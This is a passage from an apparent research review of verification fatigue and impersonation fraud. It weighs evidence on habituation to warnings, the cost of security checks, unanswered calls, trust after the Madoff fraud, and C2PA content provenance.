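Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Unknown to the students, the apps were safe, so those who ignored a notice came to no harm and may have concluded that the notices exaggerated the danger. But students in both groups could have concluded this, and those who saw changing notices still rejected more of the apparently dangerous apps, so inattention probably explains at least part of the decline. The results also exclude 32 students who gave up within about a week. If those students found the task most tiresome, the experiment understates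 the effect.

For impersonation fraud, these findings apply best to standard messages, such as a bank's reminder never to share a passcode. Real scams vary much more, which should slow habituation. Habituation also doesn't explain what happened to Ian, the Barclays customer, who noticed the warning in his texts and raised it with the fraudster.

One of NIST's recommendations was to design security so that people can make consistent decisions. Warnings that keep changing can still fit this recommendation if only their appearance changes and the choice stays the same. But customers who are used to varied warnings from their bank may find it harder to recognise a fake one.

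### A limited budget of effort

People may also notice a warning and decide that they have done enough. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. The employees weighed the burden of a rule against its benefits to themselves and their employer. The researchers found that employees complied up to a point, after which compliance waned. They called this limit the compliance budget and advised managers to treat it like any other budget, using it where compliance matters most.

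If such a budget exists, unrelated demands all draw on it. An employee who has spent the morning logging in to different systems may have no patience left to ring a supplier about a change of bank details. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 employees of a US government organisation to write down every time they had to prove who they were over 24 hours. They recorded an average of 23 occasions each, according to SecureIDNews' *NIST studies authentication events*. The count is rough, because one person included unlocking his car and others left out showing a badge to a guard.

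A later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, *Comply or die is dead*, also found that people broke security rules because they thought the rules conflicted with their work. This supports the idea that effort matters, but interviews can't show that people have a fixed amount of it to give. To test that, researchers would have to add a security task to some employees' days and see whether they began to neglect other security tasks.

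At work, a manager can decide which demands to drop, but nobody has that role in private life, where a bank, a phone company and a tax office may each ask the same person to take one more precaution. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compares such organizations to villagers who overgraze a shared pasture, because each uses up people's attention without having to compensate them for it.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

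Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often being sensible rather than lazy. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley's main example was the advice to read web addresses closely to spot phishing sites. He estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage earned that in less than three minutes, so advice that took longer than that each year would use time worth more than the losses it prevented, even if it worked perfectly. If every user spent one minute a day reading addresses, that time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

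Herley also compared the time users would spend reading addresses with the time victims lose to phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours dealing with the consequences. That averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year, while reading addresses would take 365 minutes, or 164 times as long.

Herley made a similar point about certificate errors, the browser warnings that appear when a website cannot prove its identity. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Nearly all the errors came from legitimate sites with faulty or expired certificates, while phishing sites generally did not use certificates. People who clicked past the warnings had learned from experience that they were false alarms.

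Herley wanted security experts to find out how much harm each threat does, drop outdated rules, rank the rest and aim them at the people most at risk. He did not conclude that people should ignore all advice. His argument relied partly on American banks refunding nearly all unauthorised withdrawals, which left customers with little to lose. Those refunds are less reassuring in impersonation scams, where victims often send the money themselves. Scam losses are now far larger than his figure for phishing, so his calculation needs to be redone.

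### When a check is worth making

A check is worthwhile on average when

chance of fraud × loss × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in scam losses works out at about $255 per American adult in 2025. A check that takes about 1 minute 45 seconds uses $1 worth of time at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. At that rate, 255 checks a year, or roughly five a week, would cancel the savings even if they stopped every scam. If they prevented only half of the losses, about 127 checks would do so. Someone who checked one message every day would use $365 worth of time to save at most $255. These figures use Gallup's central estimate, but its margin of error means the loss per adult could be as low as $124 or as high as $427.

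The result reverses if people check only large or unusual requests. Half of the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less, so together they contributed at most $250, or about 6%, to the average loss of $4,371. At least 94% of the money, or about $240 per adult, was therefore lost to scams that cost more than $500.

Suppose someone gets 20 requests a year that could cost them more than $500. Checking all of them would take $20 worth of time. If those checks prevented only half the losses from larger scams, they would save an average of $120. Each check could then take ten minutes and still pay for itself.

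The same test works for a single contact. The figures in this table are invented.

| Contact and check | Chance of fraud | Possible loss | Chance that the check catches it | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine message, confirmed through a known number | 0.1% | $200 | 80% | $0.16 |
| Unusual request, confirmed through a known number | 2% | $2,000 | 80% | $32 |
| Unusual request, judged by the caller's voice | 2% | $2,000 | 10% | $4 |

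A spending threshold would be a poor rule on its own. Ian's fraudster asked for passcodes, not a payment, and a scammer who knew the threshold could ask for several smaller sums. People would also need to treat requests for codes, account access or secrecy as unusual, however little money is involved.

This calculation doesn't count victims' distress or the hours they spend dealing with the consequences. Gallup's total also covers only the money that scammers took despite the checks people already make. Losses would presumably rise if everyone stopped checking, so $255 understates what checking is worth overall. The average also hides large differences between people. Someone with substantial savings has more to lose than $255 suggests, and losing all of them would do more harm than the dollar figure implies.

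The calculation also leaves out fatigue, which would make each further check harder, and other drawbacks of checking, such as offending an honest caller or delaying a genuine payment. A bad check can even increase the loss, as the fake video meeting at Arup seems to have done.

### Whether willpower runs out

NIST's researchers thought that security fatigue comes from having to make too many decisions. Unlike the arithmetic above, this explanation depends on people getting tired. According to eWeek, Mary Theofanos, who co-wrote the study, said that people who are tired of deciding either avoid further decisions or fall back on habit. This resembles the theory of ego depletion, which holds that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task.

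Psychologists have argued about ego depletion for years. A large replication in 2016 cast doubt on it. Roy Baumeister, who helped originate the theory, and Kathleen Vohs called the replication a "misguided effort" in a published reply, listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. In 2021, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* pooled results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found a tiny effect (*d* = 0.06) that could easily have been due to chance.

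Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that earlier experiments had not tired people enough. They had 2,078 people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to resist looking at something, then take another test of self-control. This time the effect was clear but not large (*d* = 0.31 to 0.35).

Both results could be right if only long, unbroken effort wears down self-control. In that case, ego depletion might affect a bank employee who verifies callers throughout a shift. It is less likely to affect someone who gets four suspicious texts spread over a day, since each takes only a moment to consider.

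Other explanations of why people stop checking do not depend on the outcome of the dispute over ego depletion. Habituation is a form of learning, and in Herley's account users weigh the effort of security against its benefits. The compliance budget may simply reflect people limiting the time they give to security because they have other things to do.

### Phishing training at work

Many employers try to keep staff alert by sending them fake phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed one such programme at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, and in 2023 it sent them one fake email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked on the link saw an error page if they were in the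 control group, or advice on spotting phishing if they were in a training group.

On average, the share of people who clicked was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more than training did, as only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The organisation also required an annual security course, but employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

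The effect is weak partly because few people read the advice. Depending on the type of training, employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but did not finish it. However, each additional static page completed was associated with about 18.5% higher odds. Employees chose whether to finish, so neither figure proves that the training itself caused the difference.

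Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that employees were tiring of training. If they were, they should have completed it less often after the first time. Employees completed 23% of the 9,049 first sessions and 24% of the 6,283 repeat sessions, so the researchers found no evidence of fatigue. They thought it more likely that employees ignored the training because security was never their main concern.

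This is some of the best evidence against the fatigue explanation, but it is not decisive. Only employees who clicked on another fake email got a repeat session, so the two percentages describe partly different groups. One email a month is also a lighter burden than daily scam attempts, and reading a training page is different from verifying a caller. Still, engagement was low from the start, which fits the possibility that people who skip precautions have often skipped them all along.

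The paper also describes a separate experiment by Lain and colleagues, in which training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. The benefit of training may therefore come mainly from reminding people that phishing exists. If so, this is a problem for employers, because people get used to reminders.

### Direct measurements of verification fatigue

ClarityCheck, which sells background checks on phone numbers, email addresses and images, surveyed 8,200 users about this kind of fatigue. In the survey, 54% described verifying people online as mentally draining, and 71% said they felt more tense when deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar contact. Among those aged 18 to 25, 62% said the "constant need to double-check" was a recurring source of stress.

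This is weak evidence. The company sells a product it presents as a remedy, so it benefits if people believe the problem is widespread. The respondents also appear to be its own customers, who were probably already more worried about strangers than most people. The announcement omits the wording of the questions, how the company chose the respondents and how many people declined to take part.

Even if the company had carried out the survey perfectly, a single set of answers could not show whether people become more tired as they check more. Anxiety about a stranger could make checking feel draining even the first time. The announcement does not compare frequent checkers with occasional ones. It does report that 12% of active users made repeat lookups every quarter and describes this as a sign that checking has become a habit, but those users may have made as few as four lookups a year each.

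The idea that repeated checking for AI impersonation wears people down is almost entirely an inference from older security research. Of the studies described here, only ClarityCheck's survey measured how tired people get from checking whether callers, videos or profiles are real. Vance and colleagues provide good evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, but that is not the same as weariness. People in the NIST interviews did describe weariness, but their complaints were mostly about passwords and alerts.

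The inference could be wrong in either direction. Calls and messages from strangers are more varied than software warnings and may threaten someone's savings, so people could stay alert for longer. But questioning a caller is awkward, which might wear people out after fewer checks. Researchers could test this with a field experiment like the one on app permissions. They would randomly assign people to confirm either a few or many of the requests they receive, and record over several months how tired participants feel and how many fakes they catch.

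## What people do differently when they expect deception

The last of the five claims is that fatigued people change their behavior. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own habits. Direct records, such as how many patients answer when a clinic calls, are scarcer. Hardly any of this research measured fatigue, so it can show that people avoid contact, but usually not that fatigue is the reason.

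### Unanswered phone calls

Most Americans ignored calls from unfamiliar numbers even before voice cloning became cheap. In a July 2020 survey of 10,211 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, eight in ten said they generally did not answer their cellphone when an unknown number called. Of all respondents, 67% said they would check for a voicemail and 14% said they generally ignored the voicemail too. A March 2018 survey for Truecaller (2018), whose app identifies and blocks callers, found that 72% of adults ignored unknown calls completely.

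The habit of not answering unknown callers does not seem to have grown much since 2020, when Pew found that 19% of American adults generally answered. AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed 1,696 adults in January 2026. Its report, *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, found that 21% answered unknown callers at least half the time. The questions differ, but both organisations weighted their samples to match the adult population, and the results are close. The figure in AARP (2025) was 25%, so the share who answer may have fallen slightly since then.

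These numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. A local television report by Vasconcelos (2026), in *Watching Your Wallet*, gave the 2026 figure as 22%, which is roughly right. But the press release, AARP (2026), put the share who answer unknown callers at 11%, probably because it counted only people who answer most or all of those calls. It apparently then added the 5% who respond to unknown texts to get "one in six adults", which would be right only if nobody did both.

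Truecaller's recent surveys seem to show a much bigger change. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) reports that 82% of Americans had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. The company sells call screening, so it benefits if people think the problem is getting worse. It also changed pollsters. *The True Cost of Spam and Scam Calls in America* (LaMont, 2024) says that The Harris Poll ran the 2024 surveys and weighted the answers to match the population. Centiment ran the 2026 survey online among 1,614 adults, and Lindberg does not mention weighting.

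The 2026 respondents look unusual. In that survey, which was about scam calls and texts, 24.8% said they had lost money in the past year. In Gallup's random sample, about 6% reported losing money to a scam of any kind in 2025.

The wording is also a problem, because ignoring one important call in a year is enough to put someone among the 82%. Suppose a person gets ten important calls a year from unfamiliar numbers and ignores each one with a probability of 16%. The chance of ignoring at least one is then about 82%, even though the person answers most of them. With ten calls, a probability of 8.5% would produce the 2024 figure, and the same probability would produce the 2026 figure if the number of important calls roughly doubled. People also usually learn that a call was important from a voicemail or a later message, in which case the caller did eventually reach them.

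Britain has a better record of change over time because Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked the same question twice. In its *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), 57% of mobile users who look at the incoming number said they at least sometimes answered when they didn't recognise it. The figure was also 57% in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out and worry about AI scams presumably rose. The data end in early 2024, so behaviour may have changed since.

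| Survey | Date | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truecaller, US | March 2018 | Ignore unknown calls completely | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, US | July 2020 | Do not generally answer unknown numbers | 80% |
| Ofcom, UK | August 2022 | Rarely or never answer unrecognised numbers | 43% |
| Ofcom, UK | January–February 2024 | Rarely or never answer unrecognised numbers | 42% |
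| AARP, US | January 2026 | Answer strangers' calls less than half the time | about 79% |
| Lindberg, US | February–March 2026 | Ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam | 82% |

People may leave calls unanswered for reasons that have little to do with fraud. When Ofcom asked mobile users why they did not answer every call, about seven in ten chose "marketing calls/spam/suspicious callers". That option covers both nuisance calls and suspicious ones, so the result does not show how many people feared being deceived. Only 6% mentioned a previous bad experience with a caller. Pew's researchers also said the reasons were unclear, and suggested robocalls, blocking technology and people's work or daily routines as possible explanations.

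If fear of impostors were the main reason people don't answer calls, the groups most worried about impostors would answer least. Pew's results only partly fit that pattern. Women were more likely than men to think that people often pose as someone else to steal information, and they were less likely to answer. But Black and Hispanic adults and people with lower incomes also thought this happened often, and they were more likely to answer than white or better-off adults. Some of them may be waiting for calls they need to take, for example about shift work or benefits. These are comparisons between groups, so individuals who worry more about impostors could still be less likely to answer.

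Some people go further and think about dropping a channel altogether. WSOC TV's *Unwanted calls* (2026) reports that Alma Oliphant and her husband were considering giving up their landline because of frequent scam calls from disguised numbers. Telecompetitor reports that in a survey by Hiya, another company that sells call screening, 34% of more than 12,000 people in six countries said scams had reduced their trust in phone calls over the previous year. But Americans in that survey also received an average of ten unwanted calls a week, which would be reason enough to dislike the phone even without faked voices.

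### Ignored messages

In a survey of Americans reported by WTOP (2026), 52% of respondents said they delete a suspicious text or hang up on a suspicious call at once, 19% said they ignore it, and 18% said they search online to find out whether it is valid. So about seven in ten dismiss the message or call without checking it.

Deleting a suspicious text is usually the right response, and the easiest. The survey can't show how many of the deleted messages were genuine, because nobody followed them up. One respondent said near-daily scam texts had made them "less trusting of most texts" from unrecognised numbers, which is the spread of doubt that the theory predicts. Truecaller found much the same behaviour in 2018, when 65% of respondents said they deleted unknown texts and 62% said they ignored them (they could choose more than one answer).

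### Doubting "almost everything" online

iProov's *74% of respondents would switch banks for deepfake protection* (2026) reports that 48% of 2,000 people surveyed in Britain and the United States said they now questioned the authenticity of "almost everything" they came across online. iProov, which calls this finding "The Great Trust Recession", sells face-scanning systems that verify identity.

One survey can't show a recession, because a recession is a decline and iProov did not report how the same people, or similar ones, had answered in earlier years. The word "now" also makes people more likely to say that they have changed. "Question" could mean anything from thinking for a moment to refusing to believe something. The answer is hard to take literally, since someone who really doubted almost everything online would struggle with routine tasks such as checking a train time.

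The same survey also asked about behaviour, where the percentages were lower. SecurityBrief UK's *AI deepfakes trigger 'Great Trust Recession' online* (2026) reports that 26% said they were spending less time on social media to avoid fake content, rising to 32% among those aged 18 to 24, and 52% said they now visited only trusted news websites. If they did, that would be sensible, since they could judge a publisher once instead of judging each story. However, people's accounts of their own screen time are unreliable, and iProov did not check them against usage records.

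The question about switching banks is even weaker evidence. In response, 74% said they would be likely to move if a competitor offered a guarantee around proving "genuine human presence", which is close to a description of iProov's own product. Only 26% said they would be very likely to switch immediately. Agreeing to a hypothetical offer is also much easier than moving a salary and a dozen standing payments.

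### Unfamiliar sellers

Gallup's interviews with 20 people from households scammed in 2025 show how suspicion can affect sellers who had nothing to do with a fraud. One woman in her fifties, who had lost money through a fake advertisement on social media, later found a necklace and earrings for her daughter's birthday on Etsy, a marketplace for small independent sellers. She told Gallup that she was afraid to buy them there.

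An honest jeweller may lose a sale because of her caution. But she was still looking for the jewellery online, and if she found it at a large retailer she might well buy it. Fraud would then have moved her spending from small sellers to well-known ones without reducing it. One interview can't show how common this is, and Gallup chose the interviewees because scams had affected them or their households.

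People who are careful in one setting aren't always careful in others. Gallup also interviewed an accountant whose office sends wire transfers only after a second person has phoned the recipient to confirm the details. She had still fallen for a fraudulent social media advertisement at home, where she had no such procedure to prompt her to verify it.

### Asking a relative to check

Some people have someone else do the checking. A man whose mother had lost money to a phishing text told Gallup that she now asks her family about every text that appears to come from a bank. If one arrives in the morning, she waits until he gets back from school. He finds this stressful, partly because he worries about what will happen if he isn't there and she decides not to ask.

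This is the closest thing in Gallup's report to verification fatigue as defined here, and the son feels it, although his mother receives the messages. A survey that asked people only whether they find checking their own messages tiring would miss it. Relying on her son also protects the mother less than it seems to. He has little advantage over her if he judges a text by its wording instead of confirming it through the bank's own app or phone number. But consulting him does add a delay, which defeats a scammer who needs an answer within minutes.

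A quarter of American adults told Gallup that they often worry that someone they care about will lose money in a scam, and the share was 31% among those living with an older relative. Among respondents whose household included someone else who was the main victim of a scam, 65% said it had harmed their own mental health or wellbeing. The amount of time people spend checking things for relatives is unknown, because neither question measured it.

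### Job interviews and first meetings

There is little evidence that people are turning to in-person meetings as a defence against fake faces and voices. In iProov's survey, 75% of respondents thought it likely that a major company could hire someone using a deepfake or a false identity. Asked about a face scan during a job application, 47% said they would agree happily, 34% would agree reluctantly if they understood how the employer would use the data, and 13% would refuse.

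Those answers describe what people would put up with. They don't show what employers now do or whether suspicion has slowed hiring. If all applicants did what they said they would, a compulsory scan would drive away about one in eight, most of them presumably honest people with privacy concerns. An employer that held interviews in person would avoid that problem but lose applicants who live far away.

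Job applicants have their own reasons to want a meeting. A woman in her twenties told Gallup that a freelance job she had found on LinkedIn was a scam. Before applying, she looked at the company's website and its LinkedIn page, which listed profiles of employees. Everything seemed legitimate, but the scammers could create or copy all of the material she checked. The interview then took place entirely in written messages on Microsoft Teams.

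On dating sites, too, meeting in person would be much better evidence of someone's identity than a video call, since workers in scam compounds use brief calls with swapped faces to reassure their targets. Gallup found that 71% of scams involving a dating app also involved text messages, so leaving the app is common in fraud, but many genuine couples do it too. The surveys described here can't show whether suspicion has changed dating, because none of them included questions about whether honest users now meet sooner, reply to fewer people or give up on the apps.

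When iProov asked people how they would prefer to prove their identity, more chose a face scan in an app (43%) than an in-person appointment (30%) or a video call (17%). This is some evidence against the idea that deepfakes are driving people offline. But the question described the scan as "secure", and people who doubt that any scan is secure may choose differently in practice.

### What unanswered calls cost

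Fear of scams can lead people to refuse calls from honest callers, including hospitals. In May 2026, Hong Kong's Hospital Authority, which runs the city's public hospitals, announced that it would begin calling patients from numbers with a standard prefix. It wanted to stop people from refusing its calls for fear of sales pitches or scams, and from missing urgent ones from emergency departments and wards. Many patients were refusing to answer, according to RTHK's *Hospital calls to come with prefix IDs amid scam fears* (2026).

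Kao reports an older case from the same city in *Hong Kong officials urged to require cold-callers use identifiable numbers*. A doctor described a woman who had ignored 17 calls from hospital staff trying to tell her that her husband had been in a car accident. She ignored them because she thought the callers were telemarketers, not because she feared AI or fraud.

American clinics had similar trouble when robocalls were the main complaint. Staff at Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York health system, told Consumer Reports that they would "call and call and call" patients referred to specialists, and eventually give up. The health system did not track the wasted time. A lawyer who advises companies on communications estimated that a wasted repair trip costs about $150 when a customer ignores the confirmation call and isn't home.

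Some people miss calls from healthcare providers because they ignore unknown numbers, but surveys differ on how many. In First Orion's *Prescribed Communication* (2022), 76% of people said they had ignored or declined a provider's call because they didn't know who it was. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by the privacy company Cloaked, one in three had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other provider by ignoring an unknown number, according to Information Security Buzz. The figures probably differ because the companies asked different questions of different people, so they are weak evidence that the problem more than halved in four years. Both companies sell products related to the problem.

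Call records suggest that fear of scams explains only part of the difficulty of reaching people by phone. *Effect of Text Messaging and Behavioral Interventions on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake* describes a randomised trial in which a health system phoned patients to offer vaccination. Staff could not reach 54.9% of the 273 patients whom they simply called, or 47.8% of the 178 in another group whom they called after the patients had texted back "YES" or "CALL ME".

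Patients who had replied in this way had good reason to expect a call, so suspicion is unlikely to explain most of their missed calls. They may have been at work or driving. The seven-point gap between the groups could be due to chance, and the groups also differed in other ways. Attributing every unanswered call to fear of fraud would therefore greatly overstate the effect.

Patients can also screen calls while still letting important ones through. In *Gauging the Changing Landscape*, a study of Hispanic women with breast cancer, one participant said she could manage if she knew her telephone appointment was between one and two o'clock. She answered in that hour and ignored other calls. This takes little effort but works only for scheduled calls.

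Opinion researchers have the longest records of the problem. The average response rate to one series of telephone polls fell from 28% in 1997 to 7% in 2017, according to Gallup's *Still Listening*. To get 1,000 interviews, a pollster needs to try about 3,600 people at the first rate and about 14,300 at the second. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) records a further fall after a brief plateau. Nearly all of this decline happened before anyone could clone a voice cheaply.

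Distrust is one of several reasons survey calls go unanswered. Clifton, of Gallup, told Marketplace that people have become harder to reach and less trusting of organisations. Some never see the call, because software has flagged or blocked it. AAPOR (2018), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, warned that many blocking tools can't tell whether a caller really is a telemarketer or a fraudster, and that genuine survey firms had found their numbers flagged. When software blocks a genuine call by mistake, the person called may never learn of it.

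Newer screening tools have not clearly lowered answer rates. Apple's iOS 26 can ask unknown callers to state their name before the phone rings. Pollsters told NOTUS's *Apple's New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry* that they feared the effect on their work. Six months after the release, CampaignHQ, which makes calls for political campaigns, had seen no significant disruption in its answer rates, according to Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts*. This may be because the feature is off by default. CampaignHQ also has the opposite interest from Truecaller, since its business depends on clients believing that people still answer.

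### Trust after the Madoff fraud

The best evidence that fraud changes the behaviour of people who were not its victims comes from Bernard Madoff's fraud, which did not involve AI. Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran an American investment firm that was revealed in December 2008 to be a huge Ponzi scheme, in which money from newer investors pays the supposed returns of earlier ones. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used a court's list to work out where victims had lived, then compared places with many victims and places with few, before and after the fraud came to light.

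People in the affected places withdrew money from investment advisers who had no part in the fraud. An adviser's assets fell by an extra 4.9% if its clients lived in an area with one standard deviation more victims per head. Advisers with clients in the more affected regions were over 40% more likely to close. Deposits at bank branches in postal districts with more victims rose by about 4% more than expected.

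Gurun and colleagues estimated the extra withdrawals across the country at $363 billion. Courts ordered $17 billion in restitution for the fraud, so the victims' losses could explain less than 5% of the total. Most of the money probably came from people who had lost nothing to Madoff but now thought another adviser might rob them. They had not returned to advisers four years later.

The reaction spread more through personal connections than through the news. The effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch, although every national channel had covered the story. Madoff had targeted Jewish investors, and withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, where people were more likely to know a victim or belong to the same organisations as one.

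The fraud surfaced during the 2008 financial crisis, when many people were moving money into banks anyway. Florida, for example, had several hundred victims and was hit especially hard by the mortgage collapse. To separate the two effects, Gurun and colleagues controlled for local house prices and compared groups that were similar in wealth, age and religion. They also checked that exposure to the fraud had no such effect before its discovery. These checks make a causal effect convincing, but the $363 billion estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it extends differences between local areas to the whole industry.

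Some of this should carry over to AI impersonation. Many people hear about scams from someone they know, since 44% of American adults told Gallup that a relative outside their household had at some point lost money to a scammer. If stories from relatives matter more than news reports, a cousin's account of a fake call could change behaviour more than many articles about deepfakes.

The comparison with Madoff fails because the two kinds of fraud give people reason to distrust different things. Madoff was who he claimed to be, and his clients learned that a respected, registered adviser could be a thief. A fake call from Barclays is evidence that a caller who claims to be from Barclays may be lying, so customers ought to doubt phone calls rather than the bank's honesty. They might then keep their money at Barclays but stop answering calls.

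Madoff's fraud was also one enormous event with victims clustered in particular towns, whereas AI impersonation consists of many smaller frauds spread across whole countries. These may gradually reduce trust, or people may get used to them. A similar study would be difficult because researchers would have no unaffected towns for comparison.

Clients withdrew the most from advisers whose business most resembled Madoff's, and less from those who also gave them personal help with financial planning. Gurun and colleagues think this personal contact had built trust. A close relationship should also protect honest people from suspicion caused by impersonation, but less reliably, because a criminal can now copy the voice of an adviser the client knows.

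### Why people keep using services they distrust

Many of the people who worry most about fraud have not changed their habits, which suggests that doubt does not necessarily drive people away from online activity. In AARP's 2026 survey, Americans rated their worry about fraud at an average of 7.1 out of 10, yet half said they took quizzes or surveys on social media and 48% said they downloaded free apps there. Both activities can expose personal data.

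People sometimes go ahead despite their doubts because they need to get something done. One woman told Gallup that she had been trying to re-register her car on what turned out to be a fake government website. She hesitated when the site asked for her bank details, but she still had to register the car, and she went ahead because she had paid that way before.

People may also rely on others to check for them. Another woman in Gallup's interviews assumed that Facebook vetted its paid advertisements. In iProov's survey, 52% thought banks should be liable for losses from deepfake fraud. A customer who expects her bank to refund any loss has little reason to stop paying with her phone, even if she distrusts much of what she receives on it.

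People can keep using a service they trust less by taking small precautions. The 67% who let calls go to voicemail in 2020, for example, could still be reached, though not immediately. People can also switch businesses without using the internet any less, as the woman looking for jewellery may have done. Growth in total online sales or digital payments therefore would not prove that trust was intact. Totals could grow while buyers moved from small sellers to large ones, or because people who had never been scammed spent more. A fall in the total would be better evidence of damage to trust, provided that changes in prices and incomes were not large enough to explain it.

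The evidence that fear of deception has caused a broad retreat from phones and the internet is weak. The share of Americans who answer unknown numbers was about the same in 2026 as in 2020, and the figures that suggest a dramatic change come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. A fall in trust in phone calls also doesn't mean that people trust one another less, since someone can distrust every unknown number and still trust their neighbours.

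### Who pays for the caution

Older people seem to give up more contact than younger people in response to a similar risk. In Gallup's survey, people of different ages were about equally likely to have been scammed in 2025, but 80% of adults aged 60 or over called scams a major threat, compared with 51% of those under 40. AARP found that 16% of people aged 50 or over answered strangers' calls at least half the time, compared with 25% of younger adults. This caution may be part of why older people are not scammed more often. It may also be reasonable if they have more savings to lose.

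Replacing calls with digital checks could burden older people even more. In iProov's survey, 32% of people aged 65 or over preferred to prove their identity at an in-person appointment, and 19% preferred to post paper documents.

Small businesses have trouble with both making and receiving calls. Paul Allen, who started a distillery in Georgia after retiring, told Consumer Reports that potential customers had become less likely to answer his calls. He still had to answer unknown numbers himself, because the caller might be a supplier, a regulator or a buyer, but many were robocalls. A fundraising consultant in the same article thought that charities were losing small donors who used to give after an annual phone call, though the charities could not say how much of any decline was due to unanswered calls.

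Large organisations can try to make themselves recognisable, but this often gives the other person more to do. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center asks patients to save a list of its numbers, with separate entries for appointment reminders, satisfaction surveys and individual surgery centres, so that their phones don't filter out its messages. In Hong Kong, the Hospital Authority's new numbers share a prefix, but patients who ring one back generally hear only a recording that names the hospital or clinic. Some staff will keep calling from numbers without the prefix, so those calls may also be genuine, and the Authority still tells patients to verify who is calling.

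## Tools that label media and authenticate calls

People are poor at telling real voices and faces from fake ones, and checking through another channel takes effort. Engineers have therefore built tools that attach evidence to a photo, recording or phone call, or analyse it automatically. A tool's effect on verification fatigue depends on whether it settles the question of authenticity before a person has to think about it or gives that person one more thing to check.

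### How Content Credentials work

Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and what edits people have made to it. The leading standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 members. Suppose a driver photographs a dented car, crops the picture and sends it to an insurer. If every device and program along the way supports the standard, the process runs like this:

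1. The camera app writes statements about the photo, known as assertions. One of them must list actions such as "created" or "edited".
2. The app computes a hash of the photo, a short string of characters that would come out differently if even one pixel changed. Storing the hash in the record ties the record to that file.
3. The app signs the record with a secret key. It attaches a certificate, in which an approved authority vouches for the holder of the key, and usually a timestamp from an independent service.
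4. The editing program repeats these steps for the cropped photo and lists the original as an "ingredient", which preserves the history.
5. The insurer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It then checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

C2PA's media labels use the same kind of certificate that websites and signed PDF files have relied on for decades (C2PA, 2025). An insurer's staff can check the certificate on a photo, so they don't have to look for signs of fakery such as odd shadows.

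### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a photo of a dented car is evidence that nobody has altered the photo or its record since signing, and that the signer had an approved certificate. It does not prove that the dent came from an accident, or even that the camera was pointed at a real car rather than a picture of one. C2PA states that its credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true.

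*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, bases trust in the record on who signed it. The signer is often the maker of a camera or program, not the person who sends the file. A signed selfie from someone on a dating site could therefore show that a certain kind of phone took the picture, but not that the person in it is writing the messages.

AI-made pictures can have valid signatures too. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, includes a sample result for an image from the company's own generator, with credentials marked "trusted". The word means that the record is sound, so anyone who took it to mean that the picture was real would be wrong.

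Researchers also dispute whether C2PA is secure. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis that included a mathematical examination of the core protocols, concludes that C2PA falls short of its claimed security and is unreliable where the stakes are high. C2PA's conformance programme checks whether products follow the specification, so it can catch a badly built product but not a flaw in the specification itself.

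Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, is more optimistic. Its *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* finds that software can validate a record with high confidence if a secure system created and signed it. An ordinary offline camera can't meet that standard unless it has special hardware to protect the signing key. The paper also describes attacks that make genuine media look synthetic, or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone could exploit the liar's dividend by using an AI editor to change a few pixels in a genuine but embarrassing photo, then citing the resulting "AI" label as proof that the photo was fake.

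### Watermarks, and why a missing one proves little

Content Credentials are usually data attached to a file, and that data often gets lost. Screenshots, resizing, format changes and uploads can remove it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. The AI generator adds a pattern of tiny changes that people can't see or hear, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. A watermark can also hold an identifier that software can use to find a stored copy of the lost credentials.

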